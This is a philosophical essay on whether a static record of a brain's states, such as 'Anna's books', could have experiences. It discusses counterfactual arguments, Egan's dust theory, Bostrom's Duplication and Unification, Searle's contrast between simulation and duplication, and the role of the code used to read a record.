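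Chalmers replies to Bishop that the two series affect beliefs differently. The chips preserve a person's beliefs, but deleting the unused paths gradually destroys them, because a belief depends partly on how somebody would respond in other situations. A robot with only some of those paths deleted may say "bright red" but no longer believe anything about its experience, so it needn't be mistaken about it.

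Bishop tried to show that losing sensitivity to input can't matter by itself. If a fault made R1's image memory hold a red square whatever was in front of its camera, R1 would stop responding to what it saw, but its program would receive the same data as before, so R1 should have the same experience. Chalmers answers that a blind person also lacks visual input but still has thought processes that could have gone differently. A humanoid that can only follow one fixed series of brain states lacks such thought processes too, and he finds it most plausible that the blind person is conscious and the humanoid isn't.

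That answer deals with the faulty camera, but it doesn't explain how the deleted paths could affect an experience that never used them. Chalmers admits that this may be hard to see at first. He points out that it is also hard to see how any physical property could affect consciousness, so we shouldn't rule out a property that concerns what a system is disposed to do. This is fair, but a neuron that fires at least does something during the experience, and the deleted path wouldn't have done anything.

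Chrisley's talk *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* (2006) presents Bishop's argument as a dilemma. If computation requires little or no causation, then whether something computes depends too much on the observer to explain consciousness. Chrisley finds it much more plausible that computation requires strong causal connections, but Bishop objects that explanations of consciousness would then depend on things that never happen. Chrisley rejects the dilemma and defends the causal view.

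### Experience that becomes partial

Mallah, in *The partial brain thought experiment*, agrees with Bishop that experience is unlikely to vanish suddenly, but doesn't agree that it has to survive. He restates Bishop's argument using components that play through a fixed series of states, then suggests removing them. Something outside the brain supplies exactly the signals the missing parts would have sent, so the rest behaves just as it would in a whole brain. The young man's left hemisphere with its cartridge is a brain of this kind.

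Mallah argues that there must be less experience as the remaining part of the brain gets smaller. He uses mental arithmetic to show how this could happen without anyone noticing. Someone with a whole brain works out that 23 + 45 = 68. Someone with part of that brain might only work out that the 2 and the 4 make a 6 in the tens column, while outside signals indicate that there is nothing to carry. They would believe that they had added two-digit numbers without knowing that 3 + 5 = 8.

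This example also raises a problem for Chalmers's reply to Bishop. Engineers could replace only the visual parts of the brain with players and leave intact the parts that form beliefs about experience. The person would still believe they were seeing red, so Chalmers couldn't say the belief had gone. Mallah adds that someone who rejects functionalism could use Chalmers's reply against the original argument, by claiming that silicon chips gradually destroy beliefs while preserving behaviour.

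For a computationalist, Mallah better explains what happens when players replace Anna's neurons. Her toothache wouldn't have to stop when somebody installed the thousandth player, and she wouldn't have to feel it fading. But his argument assumes that a player contributes no more to the experience than an empty space does. Bishop would say that a component with the right activity contributes as much as the original. Mallah's partial brain argument also doesn't explain Maudlin's severed synapse, because in that case every part that was active is still there.

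### Whether idle parts can matter

A computationalist can reject supervenience on activity and accept that idle parts affect experience. Some ordinary properties, such as safety, also depend on idle parts. A climber with a slack safety rope may make the same movements as one without a rope, but is safer because the rope would catch them in a fall. If the rope rots, the climber becomes less safe before anything else changes.

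A belief is quite like being safe, since it concerns what somebody is ready to say and do. A toothache seems more like moving up the rock. Maudlin accepts that intelligence depends on dispositions more than a tickle does, but thinks Olympia raises a problem even for intelligence. She would solve a problem by exactly the same movements whether or not the pieces of metal were in place, yet she would count as intelligent without them and stupid with them. This isn't so absurd, because we often judge whether someone understands an answer by what they would say if the question were different. It is much harder to accept that the metal could stop a pain.

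In *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, Klein tries to keep supervenience. He agrees that consciousness depends on activity, but denies that computation requires all the unused structure. In his view, computational activity depends only on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that carries it out. A system can therefore run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them. If Turing's wheel lost the parts needed only for the two unused cases, it could still run the three-state machine on the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1.

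Rusty chains and pieces of metal are no longer a problem for Klein, but the drum might be, because it also changes from one position to the next, as does the rock. One way to exclude the drum would be to require that the actual input help cause each change. But then Olympia's arm wouldn't be running the program either, because it slides along without using the water level. Bartlett argues that Klein's attempt fails, and anyone who wants to revive it has to find a condition that excludes rocks and drums without bringing back the parts that never operate.

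Maudlin concludes that computation isn't enough for consciousness. He allows that a silicon brain, or one made of water pipes, could be conscious, and that a conscious system might have to carry out a certain computation. But he argues that the system's activity must itself support the structure of the program, and that its parts must really affect one another. Olympia fails this requirement because its arm carries out the activity while motionless machinery supplies the missing dispositions.

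This seems the most promising of the answers, and it preserves most of functionalism. A toothache could still depend on how the parts of a brain work together rather than on what they are made of. But it is hard to say when one part affects another. When the machine replays Anna's record into a brain with intact synapses, a neuron may receive both a pulse from the machine and the usual signals from its neighbours. If either would have been enough to make it fire, it isn't obvious which one did. A common test of causation is whether the neuron would have fired without a given signal. This test is also counterfactual, though it concerns a signal that actually arrived.

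### A book that replays nothing

All these answers rule out Anna's books. Idle machinery that could respond to a change may matter to experience, but the books have none. They don't go through the changes that Klein requires, and their pages don't affect one another in the way Maudlin's account requires. If experience becomes more partial as players replace neurons, it is gone by the time only the record remains.

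Bishop's argument gives P4 more support than Maudlin's does. If R1 is conscious because of its program, and R2 has the same experience, then consciousness doesn't require each state to arise from the one before as the program specifies. Someone who accepts this can't exclude the books merely because their pages don't carry out the program's transitions. But R2, unlike the books, still goes through its states one after another.

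Supervenience on activity, which causes so much trouble for computationalists, rules out experience in the books even more directly. A closed volume of Anna's life and a closed blank notebook are both doing nothing, apart from the slow ageing of the paper. If experience depends on what a thing is doing at the time, the numbers printed in the volume can't give it experiences that the notebook lacks. Hardly anyone thinks the blank notebook has experiences, and if it has none, neither does the volume.

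Having a machine turn the pages at the right speed wouldn't help, because it could turn blank pages in the same way. For the numbers to affect what happens, something would have to read them and act on them, as the machine with a wire to every neuron does. Even if the brain wired to that machine had a toothache, the activity would be in its neurons, and the books would only specify when they fire.

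## The view that the data alone are enough

Most computationalists want Anna's books to turn out mindless. A few people think the computational theory implies that the books would have a mind. They argue that if a mind is a pattern in a series of states, it shouldn't matter what produces the states, or whether anything does. The best-known case for this view comes from a science fiction novel.

### A man who counts to ten

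In *Permutation City*, Egan (1994) imagines a future in which computers can run a detailed model, called a Copy, of someone's brain and body. Paul Durham makes a Copy of himself to experiment on. The Copy, Paul, remembers being Durham, lives in a simulated flat and thinks seventeen times more slowly than Durham does. In each trial, Paul counts to ten. A second Copy does the same with nothing altered, and neither Copy knows which of them is the control.

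The computer normally works out a complete description of Paul for every thousandth of a second of his life. In the first experiment, Durham lengthens this interval in stages to ten seconds, so that complete descriptions exist only for the start and end of the count. Paul still hears himself say every number. He prods a cut on his arm, and it stings. His brain at the end of the ten seconds will include a memory of the sting, but he thinks pain is more than the memory of pain, so he wonders where the sting he feels now comes from. The computer does produce many partial results while working out each complete description. Paul asks himself whether he is the data, the process that generates the data or the relationships between the numbers.

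In the second experiment, the computer again produces a complete description for every thousandth of a second, 10,000 in all, but computes them in different orders. It first works backwards, then does the odd-numbered states before the even-numbered ones, then every hundredth state in a hundred passes, and finally all of them in a pseudo-random order. Paul counts smoothly each time. He thinks of himself as dust that has somehow assembled itself into a person.

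Durham can't speak to Paul live during these trials. A late state of Paul's brain would have to include a memory of what Durham had said, so the computer couldn't work out that state until Durham had spoken. Paul instead watches a recording while the computer works out his moments in shuffled order, and he notices nothing odd.

### From shuffled moments to dust

The essay *Dust*, which criticizes the novel, quotes Paul's conclusion that the causes and effects in the computer can't have been essential to his experience, because they ran in a different order from it. He concludes that only the pattern mattered, and that the same experience might as well have arisen by chance.

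This view, the dust theory, holds that if events anywhere in space and time would form the pattern of a conscious life when put in some order, then that life exists, even if no event causes the next. In *Simulated Leibniz*, a 1998 review of the novel, Shalizi describes the idea as the claim that every consistent ordering of events looks as real from inside as any other. He needed about half a day to argue himself out of it, and wasn't completely certain that he had succeeded.

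Moravec reaches a similar position without telling a story. The relationships inside a simulated world stay the same if the computer runs slowly, stops and starts, or stores its numbers in Roman numerals. Only people outside need a viewing program to see what is happening. In principle, that program could be a huge table that pairs each state of the machine with a picture of the simulated world. With a big enough table, the machine could be just a ticking clock. Moravec adds that even the clock is unnecessary, because an observer can turn the pages of a book at any pace. If the machinery can be reduced to nothing without the inhabitants noticing, he doubts that their world ever depended on it.

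This argument is appealing because each step removes something that nobody inside could detect. A critic who thinks that speed, order or causation matters has to explain how it affects a life that would seem the same without it. But Paul's failure to notice anything proves little, because he would remember counting to ten either way, as with the playback from a disk. In *The Dust Theory*, a set of questions and answers that he first published in 2007, Egan agrees that the experiments prove nothing, because the starting state determines the final one however the computer gets there.

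### Working out the end first

Egan also concedes that the second experiment would almost certainly be impossible as he wrote it. To find Paul's state at the end of the ten seconds, the computer would have to calculate thousands of intermediate states. He suggests that it could do this in an unusual code and then produce the ordinary descriptions in any order. But the coded calculation would still run from beginning to end, with each state leading to the next. A computationalist can say that Paul had his experience during that calculation and that the shuffled descriptions only record it.

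Some simple systems do allow a jump. With the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, the three-state machine ends in the state given by the remainder when 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 is divided by 3, which is 0. Someone can work out any other state the same way, directly from the inputs and in any order. But then no state depends on any other, so a mistake in the third state leaves the fourth unchanged, like a misprint in Anna's books.

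Egan mentions Hashlife, a real algorithm that can sometimes skip enormous numbers of steps in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. He doubts that anything similar would work efficiently for a human body. Even if it did, a computationalist who denies P4 could answer that when the states come from one another, a computation takes place in the usual order somewhere, and that otherwise the computer is only filling in a record.

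### Is causation just correlation?

Egan doesn't take the dust theory very seriously, though he says he has yet to hear a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. Some readers have told him that a series of states can be conscious only if the states are causally related. He replies that, on the dust theory, causality is nothing more than correlations between states.

That is a large claim, since things often go together without one causing the other. A falling barometer goes with a coming storm because low pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down doesn't start a storm. Anna's pages are related in the same way. Someone who knew how her brain worked could predict much of page 41 from page 40, but only because both pages came from her brain. Philosophers who follow David Hume in analysing causation as a kind of regularity also have to distinguish barometers from the causes of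 storms, and they can apply the same test to the books.

*Dust* makes a different objection. If the ordering and coordinates can be chosen freely, a single 0 and a single 1 would be enough for anybody's life, but then the rule for arranging them would have to contain all the information. The essay reprints a 1999 joke in which Egan's final novel is a white card with a spot of ink, since every possible story is potentially there.

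A dust theorist can answer, as people do about Putnam's rock, that the right ordering exists whether or not anybody finds it. The case for Anna's books doesn't depend on this answer, because their numbers are on the page, in order and in a simple code. So someone can believe that the books are conscious and still think the dust theory is nonsense.

### What exactly is supposed to be conscious?

The most literal view is that the physical book is a person. In the forum discussion *Mental Models Of People Can Be People*, Nox ML comes close to this view by claiming that "the conscious experience is the data". Nox ML thinks this resolves the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain why any physical process should come with experience. Nox ML also denies that the number 2 exists apart from physical things, so the data would have to be in something physical, such as a brain or a book.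 But in the same comment, Nox ML describes consciousness as a certain type of data and computation. If the computation is necessary, a closed book has no experiences, and Nox ML's view is closer to ordinary computationalism than the quoted claim implies.

Moravec, by contrast, follows Plato in thinking that mathematical objects exist whether or not anybody thinks of them or writes them down, and he counts minds among them. The physicist Max Tegmark likewise argues that the physical universe is a mathematical structure and that all such structures exist. The reader who went from a program to a single unwritten number reached a similar view. On all these views, Anna's toothache belongs to the structure, and the printed numbers are at most a way of finding out about it. Yee (1995), in a review of *Permutation City*, points out that the dust theory doesn't need this Platonism, because somewhere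 there will always be physical particles that fit the required pattern.

The logician Bruno Marchal also starts from arithmetic, but he denies that any number is conscious. When he says that a number can think, this is shorthand for saying that, relative to some system for computing, the number takes part in true arithmetical relations that mirror what a person's brain does. A number can do this only in relation to such a system, a little as someone can be a sister only in relation to a sibling. Marchal thinks the person associated with all the equivalent states can be conscious, but that a body, like a number, is not.

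These views differ on what happens if somebody burns Anna's books. If the books themselves are conscious, the fire destroys a person. On Moravec's view, it removes one way of observing a life that exists anyway, and on Marchal's, it destroys only ink, which was never the person. Only someone who holds the literal view accepts the book argument's conclusion as it stands, that the *stack* is a person living a life.

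### A life in the block universe

A defender of the literal view can try to remove the contrast between a life that happens over time and a book that doesn't change by appealing to the block-universe view, according to which the past, present and future all exist equally. On this view, Anna's birth and death are at different places in time, much as Rome and Oslo are at different places on the globe. Relativity gives this some support, because observers in relative motion can disagree about which distant events are happening now, and physics gives no reason to prefer one observer's "now" to another's.

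If this is right, Anna's whole life is an unchanging arrangement in four dimensions. Her toothache is located in March, but it doesn't come into existence then or go out of existence in April. Her life and the books are then both fixed series of states, one laid out in time and the other in space. Why should her life include a toothache if the books don't?

An unchanging whole can contain changes. On the block view, a kettle heats up if it is hotter at one time than at an earlier one, and the whole block doesn't have to heat up as well. Laws and causes also connect the parts of Anna's life. A cavity in February leads to signals in a nerve in March, and if a dentist had filled the tooth, what happened in the nerve would have been different. The ink on one page has no such connection to the ink on the next.

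The block universe contains the books and every blank notebook. If belonging to an unchanging arrangement were enough for experience, the notebooks would have experiences too. A defender of the view that the data alone are enough therefore needs something that Anna and her books share and the notebooks lack, and that has to be the pattern of numbers. The block universe gives no new reason to think that this pattern is enough.

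Relativity, which makes the block universe attractive, preserves the causal order that the dust theory discards, and this suggests that the order matters. Paul notices in the novel that one observer's time can look stretched to another, but that relativity never cuts time up and shuffles it. Observers can disagree about the order of two events only if neither could have affected the other. If one could have caused the other, all observers agree on which came first.

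This answer holds if there are causes in the block universe. Most people who believe in it think there are, because one event can depend on another without any flow of time. Someone who reduces causation to correlation can reject the answer, but then has to explain why a falling barometer doesn't cause the storm that follows. The argument does show that it isn't enough to say that books don't change, because in one sense Anna's life doesn't change either.

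### If the life exists anyway

The characters in *Permutation City* design a simulated world, start it on a computer and expect it to continue after the computer stops. Shalizi objects that this makes no sense under their own theory, because that world already exists whatever they do. Printing Anna's numbers would be just as pointless. If every structure exists whether or not anyone writes it down, she would have a mental life without the books, and so would every possible person nobody has recorded.

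Moravec accepts some hard moral consequences of this. He argues that someone who runs a realistic simulation of people writhing in pain is not necessarily more wicked than a novelist with unhappy characters, because the suffering exists in any case and both only look on. He thinks mistreating people matters more than mistreating characters in a book because the effects are more likely to spread into our own future. By this reasoning, a dentist who gives Anna an anaesthetic doesn't reduce the amount of pain in existence. The dentist only steers towards a world in which this Anna is comfortable, while equally real Annas suffer elsewhere. I find this at least as hard to believe as the idea that a book could be conscious.

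The view is attractive partly because it seems to explain why mathematics describes the physical world so well, but Nox ML argues that it can't. Its example is an artificial intelligence that lives inside the Game of Life, discovers that 2 + 2 = 4, and notices that two apples put with two more make four. The rules and the starting pattern of cells determine everything it will ever observe. A separate realm of mathematics would make no difference to those observations, so it couldn't explain them. The argument removes one reason for believing in such a realm, but doesn't show that there isn't one.

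### Why is experience so orderly?

Egan himself rejects the pure dust theory because the universe is far too orderly. An observer needs enough order to last for a while and have a sense of existing. Under the theory, vastly more arrangements would surround such observers with chaos than with uniform laws. Smith (2000) had already made the same point in a mailing list post, *Re: Permutation City*.

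The three-state machine shows how rare order is. The numbers 0, 1, 2, 2, 0 have 30 distinguishable orders, and only six of them obey the machine's rule. Longer sequences do much worse. At each step there are three possible next states, and the rule allows two of them, so the share of all sequences that obey the rule for 100 steps is

(2/3)^100 ≈ 2.5 × 10^−18.

The natural reply is that nobody should be surprised to be in an orderly sequence, since the others contain no observers. This explains only the order that observers have needed so far. Of the sequences that have obeyed the rule for 100 steps, a third break it at the next step, and fewer than 2% obey it for another ten. If all continuations exist and count equally, Anna should expect the laws of nature to fail at any moment. Nox ML gives the example of a pink elephant suddenly appearing in the room. Marchal calls this difficulty the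 white rabbit problem and admits that his own theory has to solve it.

Moravec's solution is that we are most likely to find ourselves in the simplest universe that could contain us. He compares the set of all possible worlds to a library of every possible book. A short phrase describes the whole library, but picking out one interesting book takes as much information as writing it. Similarly, in Moravec (1999), *Alternate deductive route to the existence of all universes*, the universes we are most likely to be in are those that need the least initial information.

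To make this more precise, suppose we write programs by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular 1,000-bit program would turn up 2^100, or about 10^30, times as often as a particular 1,100-bit one. A program for a universe with steady laws would usually be shorter than one that also specifies when the elephant arrives, so steady universes would be much more common.

This is a good reply if something like the coin tosses is true. But the claim that every structure exists doesn't involve coins or imply that some structures count for more than others. A commenter on *getting over dust theory* suggests that lawful simulations may have a higher density of observers, but that would need a separate argument too. Someone who thinks only that Anna's books are conscious doesn't face this problem, since they needn't believe that every possible book exists.

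### Would a second set be a second life?

Suppose the printer makes another set of Anna's books. Would there then be two experiences or one? Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks a similar question about two brains in exactly the same conscious state. He argues that there are two experiences, a view he calls Duplication. He calls the view that there is only one Unification.

His moral argument is that if Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would be harmless, because it would add no pain. In an infinite universe, every possible human brain state probably already occurs somewhere, so under Unification nobody could ever cause pain. In a mailing-list post, Marchal calls this wishful thinking (Bruno 2008). He says ethics still matters even if all experiences occur, because some histories are rarer than others relative to where we are now.

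Marchal is right that a theory can be true and have awful consequences. But Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine scientific evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, a few observers will get a reading of 3.1. The reading of 2.7 is good evidence because far more observers get it when it is correct. Under Unification, each exact experience occurs only once however many brains have it, so the misleading readings would be as common as the accurate ones. Marchal's distinction between rare and common histories seems to need some way of counting too.

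Both answers are awkward for the literal view of the books. If Unification is true, the first printing adds no experience, because Anna's brain has already been through all those states. If Duplication is true, printing 1,000 sets adds 1,000 toothaches, so the printer has a strong moral reason to leave out March, the month of Anna's toothache.

It is also unclear what to count when counting minds. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious program. Somebody splits every wire lengthwise with a layer of insulation, then moves the two halves apart. One mind has become two, and he argues that this happens when the insulation is added. Before that, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would have flowed through the lower half. Afterwards, each half would work independently.

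Anna's pages are independent of one another, so if there are two sets, page 41 of one depends no more on page 40 of the same set than on page 40 of the other. With two sets of a five-page record, we can take each page from either set, which gives 2^5 = 32 complete sequences. Two sets of a 1,000-page record give about 10^301. It seems absurd that printing one more set creates that many lives. A defender could count only pages in the same binding, but someone persuaded by Paul's scattered moments has already agreed that it doesn't matter where the moments are.

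Bostrom's treatment of unreliable computers also counts against the idea that the dust has an experience. If each component gives the right output 99% of the time, the chance of 1,000 correct operations in a row is about one in 23,000. When a lucky run like this exactly matches a conscious program, Bostrom thinks it would be arbitrary to say that the experience disappears at some precise level of unreliability. He suggests that the amount of experience gradually decreases as the components become less reliable, so that a system might have 0.85 of a mind, and that there is none once the outputs are completely random. Dust that happens to match Paul's ten seconds is at the random end of this scale, because no speck makes the next state in the pattern more likely.

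## Representing a mental state and being one

Anyone who thinks that Anna's books have her experiences needs the strong reading of P2. Critics reply that P2 sounds true only because people take it to mean the weaker claim that the numbers describe her states. A nurse who writes 38.5 on a chart has described a patient's temperature exactly, but the chart has no fever. A nurse who uses Fahrenheit would write 101.3 for the same fever, so neither number can be the fever.

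Several steps connect a page in Anna's books to her toothache. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, distinguishes three levels at which we can describe a computer. At the physical level, there are voltages or toothed wheels. At the syntactical level, we treat these as tokens of a type, such as 0 or 1. At the symbolic level, we take the tokens to stand for letters, numbers or images, which may stand for further things. In Anna's books, a mark in ink counts as a numeral, the numeral stands for a number, and the number stands for how active one neuron was. The activity of many such neurons made up her toothache, if the toothache was something in her brain. Only this last step is constitution, the way streets and houses make up a town. The earlier steps are more like the relation between a map and the town.

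A computationalist may object that the fever is a bad comparison, because a computational state is just a place in a computation. State 2 of the three-state machine is whatever state remains unchanged on input 0 and changes to state 0 on input 1. But a printed 2 doesn't change to another state on any input, so it can only represent the state that Turing's wheel can be in. The strong reading of P2 therefore fails even for a three-state machine, and we can reject it without a theory of consciousness.

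This reply also works against the single-page argument, which doesn't depend on P4. A page that holds the numbers for one instant of Anna's life describes that instant, but nothing on the page is in the state described.

### A storm that leaves everyone dry

Searle calls this the difference between simulation and duplication. In *Can Computers Think?*, he points out that programmers can simulate rainstorms in the home counties, warehouse fires in East London and the flow of money through the British economy. Nobody expects the simulated storm to get anyone wet or the simulated fire to burn down a house. He asks why anyone in their right mind would expect a simulated mind to have mental processes.

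Duplication requires the right causal powers, though not the same material. A diesel engine that drives a car at 75 miles an hour needs at least as much power as a petrol engine that does the same. Searle likewise allows that Martians with green slime in their heads could have minds, if the slime could do what a brain does. He uses the Chinese Room to argue that running a program can't be enough. He even denies that the 0s and 1s in a computer stand for numbers, since they are "just numerals". If he is right, Anna's books don't contain any numbers until somebody reads the ink as numbers.

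The storm is a good comparison for the books, but it doesn't settle the case of a running computer. We know that a storm wets people by dropping water on them, but we don't know what a system has to do to have a toothache. Computationalists think it has to carry out a certain computation, and a simulation can do that. Searle suspects that people believe this only because they are behaviourists or secretly think of the mind as something outside the natural world. A better reason is that if what matters about a brain is how it processes information, a computer might do the same thing, whereas no computer program drops water.

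Kanai and Ma distinguish four relations that people tend to confuse when arguing about simulated brains. The last column applies their definitions to Anna's books.

| Relation to Anna's brain | What it requires | Anna's books |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Someone interprets the system's states as standing for hers | Yes, for a reader who has the code |
| Implementation | The system's states change as her computation requires, whatever the input | No |
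| Intrinsic realization | As for implementation, and the states are real divisions in the system that affect what it does | No |
| Duplication | The system also has the same physical make-up at the relevant level | No |

One system can stand in the first relation and the third at once. A working pump in a classroom can model the pump next door and still pump water. Calling something a simulation therefore describes how people use it without identifying anything it lacks. Kanai and Ma conclude that anyone who denies that simulations can be conscious has to name the structure they lack. They prove that if consciousness depends only on a system's own causal organization, any system with the same organization has the same conscious properties. They admit that this follows almost immediately from their definitions, so the dispute is about whether consciousness does depend only on that organization.

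Defenders of computational theories also have an answer to the objection that simulated water isn't wet. Simulated water doesn't wet the computer, but inside the simulation it may make a virtual body float and dissolve virtual salt. Whether that counts as wetness depends partly on how we define the word. A book that records a simulated storm lacks even these virtual effects, because the rain recorded on one page doesn't soak the street recorded on the next.

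### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) makes a more ambitious version of Searle's argument, trying to show that no computation could be enough for experience. He argues that computation is a way of describing physical events, and that it requires an experiencing agent, whom he calls a mapmaker. He distinguishes simulating a process from instantiating it, which means having the physical dynamics that constitute the process. For example, a graphics chip can simulate photosynthesis in every detail without producing any glucose.

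The argument starts from the difference between a stable physical state and a symbol. A transistor can settle at 5 volts on its own, but Lerchner says this counts as a 1 only if someone has decided which voltages count as the same symbol. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it makes no difference to the computation if the engineers have put both voltages in one class. He also thinks the concepts people attach symbols to come from experience. Someone gets the concept of red by seeing red things and picking out what they share. On his view, computation needs symbols, symbols need concepts, and concepts need experience, so a theory on which computation produces experience has the order backwards.

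Lerchner thinks Anna's books and a computer running her brain are both maps. He thinks a conscious machine would be conscious because of its physical make-up, not its program. He doesn't say that only living things can be conscious.

One of Lerchner's supporting points is that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and never because anything hurts. But the neurons in Anna's jaw also fire because a voltage crosses a threshold, so if this shows that there is no pain in the computer, it seems to show that there is none in Anna either. Lerchner can answer that her pain is physically made up of events like these, and so has whatever effects they have. A computationalist can say the same about the voltages in the computer.

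Lerchner's example of an artificial heart is more useful, though perhaps not in the way he wants. A mechanical heart pumps blood but releases no hormones, and patients who have one often suffer as a result. He concludes that the device instantiates only a crude map of a heart. But it really does pump blood, so it duplicates one thing that hearts do and leaves out another. We would need to know whether experience is more like the pumping or more like the hormones. Lerchner thinks that replacing neurons with chips that copy only their electrical signals would also leave out something essential, but that assumes the rest of what a neuron does matters to experience.

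The main argument moves from what it takes to *describe* something as a computation to what it takes for the computation to occur. The wheel's positions are 0, 1 and 2 only because people chose to call them that. But the wheel would still turn when it is free and stay still when someone holds the lever, even if nobody had ever thought of numbers.

Bishop, whose two robots were meant to refute functionalism, agrees with Lerchner here. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) trace Lerchner's view to Searle and to Alfred Korzybski's saying that the map is not the territory. They argue that even if we treat computation as a property of real mechanisms, someone still has to choose which states to distinguish and where the system ends. Geographers make similar choices when they count the mountains in a range, and the rock exists whatever they choose. Such choices would be a more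 serious problem if they determined whether Anna had a toothache, since she either has one or doesn't. So a computationalist does have to explain which divisions really exist, as Chalmers's matching parts and Kanai and Ma's third relation were meant to do.

### Changing the code

Lerchner's point is far stronger against a book than against a wheel. A reader might decode the record 0, 1, 2, 2, 0 by adding a key to it, place by place, and keeping the remainder of each sum after division by 3.

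| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Key | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Result | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With this key, the record of a machine that moved about becomes the record of one that stayed in state 1 the whole time. Other keys give other results. To get any particular string, the reader works out the key by subtracting the record from it:

key = wanted string − record (mod 3)

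There are 3^5 = 243 strings of five numerals and 243 keys, and each key, applied to a given string, produces a different result. The right key can therefore turn any string into any other of the same length. Cryptographers use this fact in the one-time pad, a cipher with a random key as long as the message. Someone who intercepts the encrypted message without the key learns only the message's length.

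The same trick works on Anna's books if the reader divides by 256 instead of 3. One key turns her toothache in March into an equally long evening at the theatre, and another turns her whole life into someone else's. The ink doesn't change. If carrying the numbers for a toothache is having a toothache, then the same page is having a toothache, enjoying a play, and having every other experience that would fit on it. Defenders of P2 therefore have to say which code counts.

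They might require a simple, fixed code that treats a given numeral the same way wherever it occurs. They would have a good reason, because a freely chosen rule may itself contain the whole life, as with the dust, and a fixed code is too small for that.

It also removes nearly all of the freedom. If the code has to keep the three numerals distinct, there are only six ways of swapping them round, and they turn 0, 1, 2, 2, 0 into these strings:

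- 0, 1, 2, 2, 0
- 0, 2, 1, 1, 0
- 1, 0, 2, 2, 1
- 1, 2, 0, 0, 1
- 2, 0, 1, 1, 2
- 2, 1, 0, 0, 2

In all six, the first numeral matches the last and the third matches the fourth. That pattern is in the ink, whatever anyone calls the marks. Anna's books use 256 characters, which we could reassign in about 10^507 ways. But a record of 2 × 10^23 characters could have any of about 10^(5 × 10^23) contents, so a fixed code can give it only a tiny fraction of them.

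Requiring a fixed code also rules out part of an example that Lerchner uses. He imagines a device that steps through a series of voltages, which one key turns into a melody, another into the same melody backwards and a third into share prices. Our record is 0, 1, 2, 2, 0, which becomes 0, 2, 2, 1, 0 when played backwards. To reverse it, a fixed code would have to turn the 2 in third place into a 2 and the 2 in fourth place into a 1, which is impossible. The share prices are harder to rule out, because the same pattern of repeats could occur in a tune, a market or a brain.

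A simple code does not rescue P2. It settles, or at least greatly narrows down, which state the numbers describe, but it gives no reason to think that describing the state is the same as having it. If every nurse used Celsius, 38.5 would be a perfectly clear description of a patient's fever, but the chart it was written on would still not have a fever.

A running machine escapes the problem because claims about it can be tested on new inputs. Suppose someone applies the key 1, 0, 2, 2, 1 to the wheel itself and claims that it is a machine that stays at 1 whatever the input. This fits the run on inputs 1, 1, 0, 1. But if somebody works the lever in the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, the wheel goes through 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, and the same key turns this into 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The claim was false, and anyone with access to the lever could have found out. Nobody can run this test on a printed record, because it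 has no lever to work. Kanai and Ma likewise conclude that a static file containing a complete map of a brain's connections is not enough, because it lacks the dynamics.

Searle (2002), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, thinks that the wheel has the same problem as the page. Philosophers say that you could make a computer out of pigeons, or out of cats, mice and cheese, because all that matters is whether we can assign 0s and 1s to the parts. Nobody says this about a carburettor, which has to produce a certain physical effect. Searle accepts that a stricter definition of a computer might avoid the result that everything counts as every computer, but he thinks that the 0s and 1s would still be assigned by us. He is right about that, but what the pigeons do when one of them pecks would not depend on what we assign, and a computationalist needs only that.

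### Sums, poems and toothaches

Some things, unlike storms, can be produced by simulating or copying them. A program that simulates a pocket calculator really does add numbers, and a copy of a poem is the poem. So "that's only a simulation" is a good objection only for some kinds of thing. Müller grants that modelling a hurricane doesn't make the hurricane a computer, but he leaves open the possibility that minds are a special case, in which modelling a mind with the right functional properties is producing one.

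But sums and poems support different conclusions. The simulated calculator adds only while it is running, and a printout of its states just contains a sum that the running calculator worked out. This analogy supports the view that a running computer could have a mind, but not the view that a book could. The book argument succeeds only if a mind is like a poem, which doesn't need anything to happen in order to exist.

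Perhaps part of a person, Anna for example, is like the score of a symphony, which can exist in many copies. Her character, sense of humour and pattern of memories might exist in two places, and people who ask whether a perfect copy of her would be Anna are thinking of her in this way. Her toothache is harder to think of like that. Photocopying a score produces another score, but no sound. Anna's toothache seems more like a performance of the symphony, because it began on a certain day in March, throbbed for a while and stopped.

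Even the poem depends on a code. The letters P, A, I and N spell "pain" to an English reader and the word for bread to a French reader. A photocopier reproduces the letters without determining which word they are.

### Who the marks are for

Another answer to the charge that the books only represent is that minds may also only represent. Bishop and Nasuto describe, and oppose, the representational theory of mind, which holds that cognitive states are relations to mental representations with content. Some versions include pains and colours as well as beliefs. If Anna's belief that Paris is in France is itself a representation in her head, nobody can dismiss the books just for containing representations.

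Her belief is about Paris, though, while the number on the page is about a neuron. This difference doesn't quite answer the objection, because one representation can inherit the content of another. A photograph of a street map is a picture of the map, but you can also use it to find the station.

More importantly, the theory treats a belief as a *relation* to a representation. Anna believes that Paris is in France only if her representation of that fact guides what she infers and does, such as which train she takes to see her sister. A sentence in a closed book doesn't guide anybody. If someone reads it and comes to believe it, the reader has the belief, not the book.

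Philosophers often say that a book has only derived meaning, which it gets from the people who write and read it. Müller mentions a washing machine that displays "End", which means something to him but nothing to the machine. A thought, by contrast, is supposed to have original meaning. On this reply, Anna's brain states represent things for her, so she can think about Paris without anyone reading her neurons.

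The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because a recording device can connect marks to a brain without anyone interpreting them. A tree's rings carry information about its age whether or not anybody counts them, and Anna's books are a bit like this, because her neurons caused the numbers. But the rings are evidence of years of growth, not the years themselves. In the same way, the marks may carry information about a toothache Anna had without there being a toothache in the book.

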